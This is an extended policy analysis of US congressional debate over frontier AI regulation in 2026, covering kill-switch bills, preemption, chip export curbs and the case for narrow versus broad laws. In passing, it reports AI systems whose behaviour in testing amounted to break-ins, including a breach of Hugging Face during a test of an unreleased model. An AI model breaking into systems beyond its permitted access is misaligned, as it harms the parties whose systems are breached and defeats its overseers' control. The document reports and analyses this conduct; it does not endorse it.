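Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled an AI markup scheduled before the August recess to focus on child safety bills, Stan reports. House Democrats were in the minority and could do little more than ask questions. In August they sent OpenAI 23 questions, with answers due by August 24. They also wanted AI executives to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange that, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026).

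The most promising bill was one that Cruz was negotiating with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week. Nobody had published the text, but people close to the talks described its main terms to Reuters, and Stan summarizes them:

- Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care, which means they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.
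- The government could block the release of some models that it judged unsafe.
- A company could challenge such a decision in federal court.
- Federal law would override state AI laws.

A duty of care is quick to draft because it sets a goal and leaves a court or agency to decide later how much precaution is enough. The power to block a model is harder to draft, and the senators were still discussing how far that power should go.

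The main dispute in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test and verify their models, while Republicans stressed the industry's role. Outside those talks, members of Congress have proposed giving the central role to the Department of Energy, Commerce or Homeland Security. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which would review models before release under their American AI Security Act.

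Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Lori Trahan prefers the Commerce Department because the public could see its work, whereas an intelligence agency would do the same work in secret, Roll Call reports. In the earlier cases, using an existing agency was the factor most consistently associated with quick passage. Many existing agencies are available for AI, but members of Congress have not agreed on one.

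Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She made her concerns public on September 9. She opposed a light approach and did not want to override state laws in exchange for a weak federal standard. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) expected a difficult path for the bill but still considered it the most likely vehicle for action that year. On September 15, Thune told reporters that he was still working with Klobuchar but was unsure whether the bill would get "any traction".

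Pressure from other members rose in the same week. Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led an appeal to House leaders on September 16 (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), and 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026).

On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks were at a standstill despite the appeals. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the election and the start of the new Congress. Only 19 days earlier, senators had been reported to be about to introduce the bill.

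### Kennedy's kill-switch request

Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana thought Congress could not pass a broad AI bill before the election, and probably not in the lame-duck session either. He therefore tried to pass a very short bill by the Senate's fastest procedure. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to equip it with a kill switch. The company, not the government, would have decided when to use it.

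On September 16 Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul said Congress should understand the technology better first. He warned that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and the software doctors use to prescribe drugs. Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* reports that Kennedy admitted his bill was imperfect but doubted his colleagues would otherwise get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

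Paul objected partly to how the bill was drafted. A bill that applied only above a compute threshold would have left out prescription software, and the FRONTIER Act already had such a threshold. A clearer definition might not have won him over, but it would have removed his best examples. The episode is weak evidence of how many senators support kill switches, since Paul could block the request by himself.

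In *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, published the day before, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's proposal, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill.

### Trump's opposition and the White House accord

President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach before the incidents. In an executive order on June 2, he directed agencies to design a system that would let developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new frontier model before other trusted partners received it, MeriTalk reports. The order barred the use of this system to require licenses or permits.

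The incidents did not change his position. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and on September 14 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Johnson said the next day that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it stopped developing the technology. He said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." When executives appealed for a slower pace, Johnson replied that any company that wanted to slow down should do so, which turned their appeals into an argument against a law.

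Johnson also announced that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

Everett and Gold reported the stall in the Senate early that morning, before the accord, so the accord did not directly cause it. But senators knew a White House meeting was coming, and some may have preferred to wait for it. Afterwards, opponents of a law could point to the accord as an alternative, although there is little direct evidence that it changed anyone's vote. It did not satisfy supporters of regulation, and in November Gottheimer was still arguing that voluntary tests were no substitute for government oversight.

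The accord could even help a later bill. Two weeks before it, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, had suggested that the industry should design its own controls first and that Congress could then write some of them into law.

### The elections and the argument over committees

On November 3, Democrats won both chambers. Lau and colleagues report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, starting in January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that the share was 65 percent among Democrats and 39 percent among Republicans.

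Those figures are weaker evidence of demand for a frontier AI law than they seem, because the question combined AI with data centers. A voter worried only about electricity bills would have been included. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which suggests that many of them were thinking of data centers when they answered.

Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans to legislate on both subjects. The new Democratic majorities will decide which bills get hearings and floor votes, but they will need at least four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted yes.

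Democrats then began arguing over which committees should write the bills. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked for a select committee on AI, a panel set up for one subject, because he thought Congress had achieved too little since the forums of 2023. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Chuck Schumer for the party leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first, and Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

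According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming House committee leaders also lobbied against a select panel to protect their own authority. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on December 1, and he had not said which side he favored.

A new select committee could speed up work on broad AI bills. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act was so broad that it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. But a select committee would shorten that process only if the House gave it the power to approve bills, and many select committees can only investigate and recommend. It would also need members and staff, which the Commerce Committee already has.

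More than 50 advocacy groups were concerned more with the people in charge than with the structure. They asked Schumer and Jeffries to appoint only chairs who would support binding rules, protect stronger state laws and refuse money from industry-backed political committees (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*). Hickok and Rotenberg want Schumer to work in public this time (*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026). They argue that his private forums in 2023 contributed to the failure of later AI bills because the press and public could not follow the discussion. Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The lack of a public record probably made the bills harder to promote, but some bills with public texts and bipartisan support also failed.

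### Weighing the explanations

A shortage of drafts explains only part of the stalemate. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act were complete bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but their sponsors did not control the schedule. Thune controlled it in the Senate, and he had no published text. Kingdon's account also suggests that a window can close when no single proposal emerges. On September 16, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided even within their own parties.

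Some of the available bill text also fit the incidents badly. The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that a company offers to others, and its definition of an incident excludes events during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach of Hugging Face began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill therefore probably would not have applied to the event its sponsors were responding to.

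The lack of visible harm is a stronger explanation. The disclosures described break-ins, and nobody had died. A president could hardly have called the danger a hoax if an AI system had just killed fifty people. Birkland's definition of a focusing event does include events that reveal the possibility of greater harm, as these incidents did. But they fit his timing condition less well, because the developers reported their own systems' behavior and could present an explanation and a remedy along with the news.

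Trump's opposition mattered most in the House, where Johnson shared it and decided what came to the floor. Its effect in the Senate is less clear. Thune and Cruz, both Republicans, kept negotiating a bill that would have let the government block a model, and Cantwell, a Democrat, publicly opposed the direction of their talks. Trump's position may have discouraged Republican senators from offering more, but Democrats had their own reasons to hold out.

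The election calendar explains the lack of a law in the autumn better than in the rest of the period. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the midterms "essentially shut". John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, also said there was little time. But Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 with an election approaching, and the election may have helped the bill by making a "no" vote risky. After the 2026 midterms, senators found time for a bill on energy permits and data centers' electricity use, voting 73 to 25 on November 9 to advance it.

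Preemption divided the people who wanted a law. The Senate draft included it, and in the House, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the FRONTIER Act, disagreed about it. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, said he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further. But the testing bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has no preemption clause, and it did not get a vote either. Paul said he objected to the scope of Kennedy's bill. Removing preemption would therefore have settled one disagreement, but it would not have put any of these bills on the schedule.

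A dispute over computer chips helps distinguish between the explanations. Starting in late October, a scandal over the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, drew attention to the company's sales to China. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after he resigned. Lawmakers revised existing bills on chip exports and circulated the new language for the annual defense authorization, a must-pass bill. The House versions of three of those bills were at least six months old when the scandal broke. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions, although the administration had agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers.

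Congress had not enacted the chip restrictions by December 1, but they had advanced much further in one month than any frontier AI bill had in four months. The Congress and the president were the same, and even less time was left. The chip bills had prepared text, a larger bill to carry them, an obvious financial loss behind them and no dispute over state laws. The comparison is imperfect because both parties also distrust China, whereas AI developers are mostly American companies that Johnson wants to see win.

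Congress has most likely not passed a law because the harm was still small enough for Trump and Johnson to refuse to act without much political damage. Throughout the period, both men opposed legislation and the incidents caused no deaths, so the evidence cannot show how much each factor contributed. Disagreement over preemption then kept the remaining supporters from uniting behind one bill. One of these conditions will change in the new Congress, when Johnson will no longer control the House floor.

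Some sponsors have not given up on the current Congress. In November, Lieu said it could still pass his kill-switch bill. Obernolte hoped the House would pass his summer package before January 3, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Cruz was already talking about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

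### The same point after Enron

A law can still follow a first shock after a long pause. WorldCom's disclosure came 205 days after Enron's bankruptcy, and until then the Senate bill had no date for a vote. On December 1, 2026, only 133 days had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. The table compares the two cases 133 days after the first shock in each.

| | Enron, mid-April 2002 | AI incidents, December 1, 2026 |
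|---|---|---|
| House | Ten days from passing Oxley's bill | No committee vote on the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate | Ten hearings finished, bill being drafted | Leadership talks stalled in September |
| President | Had proposed his own reforms | Opposed new restrictions |
| Control of Congress | One chamber for each party | Republicans in both, Democrats from January |

Enron had also done far more damage, costing investors billions of dollars and many employees their savings. Congress still passed a law only after more than half a year and a second scandal, so the lack of an AI law after four and a half months is not surprising.

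The cases differ more in what Congress did in the meantime. Paul Sarbanes used the months after Enron to hold hearings, bargain with Republicans and get a bill through his committee, which he could do because Democrats controlled the Senate. In 2026 the members most eager to regulate AI did not chair any committees, and the Republican chairs did not agree on the text of a bill.

Pending bills will also expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If a second AI shock followed the first by the same interval as WorldCom followed Enron, it would come on February 11, 2027, less than six weeks into that Congress. Unless a committee worked unusually fast, the Senate would not have a committee-approved bill ready, whereas it had one on the day of WorldCom's disclosure.

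### What the House caucus plans to do after an incident

George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 to speed up Congress's response to AI incidents. After a significant incident, the caucus plans to bring together AI developers, technical experts and government officials to brief members and their staff, and then to identify possible policy responses. Lau and colleagues report that it would also use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused the incident.

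Between incidents, the caucus plans to develop proposals and endorse existing bipartisan bills. It also wants to keep congressional offices informed, speak publicly about AI safety, and give members outside the main committees a way to contribute.

The AI safety caucus's membership may matter more than its briefings. It includes Obernolte and Trahan, who disagree about preemption, and Lieu, Gottheimer and Greg Casar, who have proposed very different laws. They could compare their texts and settle some disputes before the next incident. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. Including the three co-chairs, one of whom, Moran, is a Republican, the total is eight Republicans out of 29.

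A caucus, however, is an informal group that cannot approve a bill, bring one to the floor or compel a company to testify. Its briefings would depend partly on the developer involved, which might have legal and commercial reasons to describe the incident favorably. Independent experts and intelligence officials could correct that account, but only if they had access to the evidence. At its launch, the caucus also did not name a bill it would support after an incident, so its members could still promote several at once.

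## Whether to pass narrow AI laws now or hold broad bills for a crisis

Supporters of federal AI rules disagree about what Congress should do before the next serious incident. Some want it to pass a narrow law soon, on something like testing or incident reports, and build on it later. Others would rather wait for a broad law with binding safety standards and a regulator that can enforce them. A broad law looks unlikely in the near future. Keith reports that at a December 1 panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect the president to sign one within a year.

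### Starting small

Representative Lori Trahan says the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with Jay Obernolte, should "just be the start", according to Roll Call. Though narrow in subject, covering catastrophic risk but not matters such as jobs and fraud, the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a dangerous model. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, Crowell & Moring reports. Senator Josh Hawley makes a more modest case for his testing bill. He thinks the administration already does some testing informally, and he wants to "put a little more process around it" so that the work continues.

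Both bills would let an agency learn its job by doing it. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 24 years when the thalidomide disaster became news in 1962, so its staff could quickly write the provisions Congress then wanted. An AI office would have to learn which tests predict dangerous behavior, how long a review takes and which results developers are likely to dispute, and it could learn little of this in the weeks after a disaster. Since laws that relied on an existing agency tended to pass quickly, a narrow law that created a working office might make a broad law easier to pass.

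Congress has already legislated on AI in small steps. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has been through the annual defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The act passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way to assess the models it uses, LawAI reports. The drafts for the following year add provisions on autonomous weapons and on buying AI systems. But these measures mostly apply to the Pentagon, and members of Congress find it much easier to give orders to a department they fund than to companies that can lobby against them.

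### The letter to Senate leaders

On September 16, 2026, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate, including John Thune and Chuck Schumer, about the AI bill then under negotiation. The signatories included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. They set three minimum conditions for any federal framework: the government must write binding safety standards instead of leaving that to the companies, independent audits must be compulsory, and states must stay free to add their own rules. They wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards."

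Their position is easiest to defend on bargaining grounds. Above all, many AI companies want Congress to set a single national rule. If Congress grants it in return for light duties, the companies have little reason to accept heavier ones later, and the states can no longer pressure them. Such a weak law would also cancel protections that people already have.

Some of the signatories have accepted a narrow law before. Encode and the Secure AI Project officially sponsored California's SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own precautions and requires no audits. As a federal bill, SB 53 would fail two of the three conditions that the same groups set for Congress a year later. But it left other states free to go further, and within ten months Illinois had copied much of the text and added compulsory audits. The groups therefore seem to object mainly to preemption, and they might support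 a narrow federal law without it.

Fear of blame is another reason for politicians to hold back. Blair Levin, a former Federal Communications Commission official, expects an AI market bubble to burst eventually. According to Broadband Breakfast, he warned that if Democrats had passed a law beforehand, voters could blame them for the losses whatever the real cause. That risk may explain why a party would hesitate, but it has no bearing on whether the law would be worth having.

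### Preparing for a disaster

John Coffee argues that investors win financial reforms only while the public is angry. His theory is the best reason to expect strong AI rules only after a disaster. If AI policy works the same way, sponsors who weaken a broad bill now to attract votes may end up with a weak bill that still cannot pass. They would do better to finish the strong version and keep it up to date. The new House caucus on AI safety, which Lau and colleagues describe as a rapid-response body for AI incidents, comes closest to this approach in Congress. But neither Coffee nor the caucus recommends rejecting useful laws in the meantime.

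Most of the broadest proposals still have to be drafted, so they cannot yet be held for a crisis or passed in place of a narrow law. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has a framework for an independent AI safety agency and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna of California plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until the government has safeguards in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. Crowell & Moring describes both as proposals for the next Congress.

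Waiting for a crisis also means the law arrives only after people have been hurt. With drugs or company accounts, Congress could be sure of a second chance to act. Some of the letter's signatories think advanced AI could threaten human survival, so a plan that needs a disaster first is poorly suited to the risk they fear.

### Distrust of laws made in a crisis

Roberta Romano's criticism of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act raises the opposite worry, that Congress will pass a ready-made bill in a panic and then be stuck with it. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, gives an example in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026). In 1998, after learning that American satellite companies might have helped China improve its rockets, Congress used that year's defense bill to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Tiahrt voted for the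 change and now regrets it. Foreign manufacturers developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of the American rules, so the law helped the competitors it was meant to hold back.

Congress did not let the president loosen the satellite rule until January 2013, more than fourteen years later. The rule's persistence supports Romano's position better than the original mistake does, because legislators also make mistakes in calm periods. Tiahrt uses the example to oppose new limits on chip exports, but that inference is weaker because satellite buyers had other suppliers, and it is disputed whether AI chip buyers do.

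### A break-even calculation

Much of this disagreement is about whether a narrow law makes a broad one less likely. It could do so by persuading members of Congress that they have dealt with the problem, which is one way Kingdon's policy windows close. It could also make a broad law more likely, by giving an agency experience and giving Congress evidence that companies are breaking the rules.

A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a broad law is worth 1 for every year it is in force. Each year there is a chance *p* that a window opens and Congress uses it to pass the law, which takes effect the following year. Over *T* years, the expected number of years without the law is

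W(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p

and the expected value of waiting is therefore

T − (1 − (1 − p)^T) / p.

If a crisis has a 20 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of none in ten years is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. The country would go without the broad law for an average of 4.46 of those ten years, so waiting would yield about 5.5 years with the law in force.

Now suppose Congress passes a narrow law at once. It is worth *v* a year until a broad law replaces it, and it changes the yearly chance of a broad law from *p* to *q*. The total value is then v × W(q) + T − W(q), and the narrow law breaks even with waiting when

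v = 1 − W(p) / W(q).

If the narrow law cuts the chance from 20 to 10 percent, the expected delay grows from 4.46 to 6.51 years and the broad law's value falls to about 3.5. To make up the lost 2.05 over those 6.51 years, the narrow law must be worth about 0.31 a year, nearly a third as much as the broad one. If the narrow law leaves the chance at 20 percent, any positive value it has is a gain.

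The table varies the inputs over ten years. The last three columns give the yearly value that a narrow law needs to break even.

| Yearly chance of a broad law | Value of waiting | Narrow law cuts the chance by a quarter | By half | To zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 40% | 7.5 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

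Waiting looks better over a longer period. If passing the narrow law halves a 20 percent chance of passing the broad one, the narrow law's break-even value is 0.18 over five years and 0.44 over twenty. If the narrow law instead raises that chance to 25 percent, the broad law alone is worth 6.2, so Congress would gain from passing the narrow law even if it did nothing useful by itself.

The 20 percent figure is probably too high, since it implies an 89 percent chance of a broad law within ten years. It counts only windows that Congress uses, and the incidents of 2026 drew plenty of attention but have not yet produced a law. At 5 percent a year, the chance over the decade is 40 percent, and a narrow law worth a tenth of a broad one breaks even despite halving that chance.

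Preemption affects *v*. If a federal law is worth 0.1 a year but overrides state laws worth 0.15, its net value is −0.05, and it can be worth passing only if it makes a broad law more likely. The letter's signatories presumably think a weak law would make a broad one less likely. A supporter of national rules would value the state laws less, or consider them harmful, and could reach the opposite result with the same formula.

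The model is misleading when a narrow law prevents disasters, because it counts the lower chance of a broad law as a loss. If compulsory testing prevented half of the disasters that would have opened a window, the chance of a broad law would fall by half even though the testing had worked. The break-even values are a fair test only where a narrow law makes Congress less willing to act, not where it makes disasters rarer.

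### What happened after earlier narrow laws

Several of the laws already described passed even though a narrower law came first. In 1998 Congress gave the FBI a limited power to obtain business records, which section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act later expanded. The 1906 food and drug law was weak, but it supported the agency whose staff drafted most of the law that replaced it.

The fee disclosure rule of 2000 is an even better example. Arthur Levitt settled for it at the Securities and Exchange Commission when he could not stop auditors from selling most other services to their clients. Enron then reported that it had paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, those figures helped critics make the case for a stronger rule, and in 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling many such services to their clients.

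Other narrow settlements have lasted. Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission in March 1938, months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and that arrangement lasted until 1962, when the FDA got control of prescription drug advertising. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows the risk of passing a law that is broad in subject but weak in effect. It left tens of thousands of existing chemicals on the market without requiring tests, and in 1991 a federal court threw out most of the asbestos ban the government had issued under it. Congress did not substantially revise the act until 2016.

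The summer of 2002 offers some support for holding out. The House had passed Michael Oxley's mild bill in April. If the Senate had quickly accepted it, President Bush could have answered the WorldCom disclosure in June by pointing to a new law. Paul Sarbanes kept working on a stronger bill and got nearly all of it enacted. But he controlled his committee as chairman and was already close to a vote, a much better position than any sponsor of a broad AI bill has now.

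These examples suggest that a narrow law is less likely to block a broad one when it leaves the rest of the subject open. Disclosure rules and small grants of power gave reformers something to extend, but the advertising settlement assigned the whole subject to a rival agency, which then had an interest in keeping it. The evidence overrepresents narrow laws that were later extended, because historians write more about broad laws that passed than about those that narrow laws prevented.

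A law that Trump signed on December 3 speeds up permits for energy projects and requires new data centers to have plans to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. If the law satisfies voters who were mainly worried about their electricity bills, sponsors of frontier AI bills could lose some of the public pressure they were counting on. The law also shows that Trump will sign a bipartisan measure related to AI when it suits his other aims.

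### Chip export limits in the defense bill

The attempt to restrict AI chip exports through the fiscal 2027 defense bill began as a series of narrow measures. A year earlier, supporters had tried to attach the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Congress dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Weeks later, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China for a quarter of the revenue.

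The supporters tried again with three other bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip exports to countries such as China, much as it can with arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where advanced chips are, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to stop supplying chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that there was already a move in July to add all three to the defense bill. The bills were therefore drafted and had a possible route to passage more than three months before the scandal that made them popular.

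That scandal began on October 29, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company and large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Huang. Beijing denies this. Megaspeed was already under investigation over possible chip smuggling. The White House's alliance with Nvidia had helped stall earlier measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, but was now an embarrassment. By November 11 the Senate's version of the defense bill contained all three measures, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports. The next day Speaker Mike Johnson said he saw a "developing consensus" for limits, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs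 gain traction* (2026).

The administration then took a narrow step of its own when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16, aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. A week later the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its export blacklist. If partial action reliably reduced the pressure for a statute, some members of Congress should have lost interest after these steps.

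The push for legislation continued. Lau and colleagues describe revised text of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. But on November 23, after Trump pressed its directors, Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned eleven days earlier. His return gave the bills new momentum, so we cannot tell from this episode what effect the Commerce Department's rule would have had by itself.

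Industry groups object much as Romano does. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the required tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Tiahrt. A smuggling scandal makes tracking easy to vote for even if the technology doesn't work. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged at a December 3 hearing that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly diverted any.

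The defense bill had no final text in early December, so the outcome was still open. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that at least a couple of the measures had up to a 65 percent chance of passing. His group campaigns on AI safety and signed the September letter, so he is not a neutral forecaster. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump would sign them because he wants the defense spending in the same bill.

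So far, the chip bills offer little support for waiting. Their sponsors never held back a narrow measure to protect a broader one. They tried to pass what they could each year, so they had text in the defense bill when the scandal came. Losing the GAIN AI Act in 2025 didn't prevent a larger package in 2026, but a weak law already in force might have. If Congress enacted only one or two of the three measures, that would better test whether passing a narrow law helps or hurts later bills, by showing whether the remaining sponsors found it easier or harder to get a vote.

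### Sunsets as a remedy

A sunset clause could answer some of the objections to both kinds of law. Romano wanted Congress to review laws passed in a crisis, and an expiry date forces it to do so. For a narrow law, the expiry date also creates a scheduled window that sponsors can prepare for, so they don't have to wait for a disaster.

The break-even model gives a rough estimate of a sunset's benefit. Suppose a narrow law halves the 20 percent yearly chance of a broad law for three years, and then its expiry brings the subject back and restores the full chance. If Congress renews the narrow law until a broad one replaces it, the value the narrow law needs to break even falls from 0.31 to about 0.20 a year. If Congress lets it lapse, that value rises to about 0.42, because the law has only three years to produce benefits. A sunset therefore helps supporters of regulation only if they expect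 to win the renewal.

Their chances depend on who loses when the law expires. Under the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the federal duties and the limits on state laws (preemption) would have ended together after three years. Companies would then have faced state laws again, giving them a reason to negotiate. Congress could instead make the federal duties permanent and let only the preemption expire, so companies would have to return to Congress to keep a single national rule. Companies would resist this, and Fiefia considers even three years of preemption too long.

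The length of a sunset also matters. Outside assessments under the FRONTIER Act might not begin until 18 months after enactment, so a three-year sunset would leave Congress about 18 months of results to judge. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing program would run for seven years, which is long enough to build a record but also for the technology to change completely. A sunset also accomplishes little if Congress doesn't know how the law has worked. The PATRIOT Act's sunsets led to new safeguards in 2006, although the administration told Congress very little about whether the powers had worked. An AI bill with a sunset should also require the agency to publish its test results, and what developers did about them, well before the deadline.
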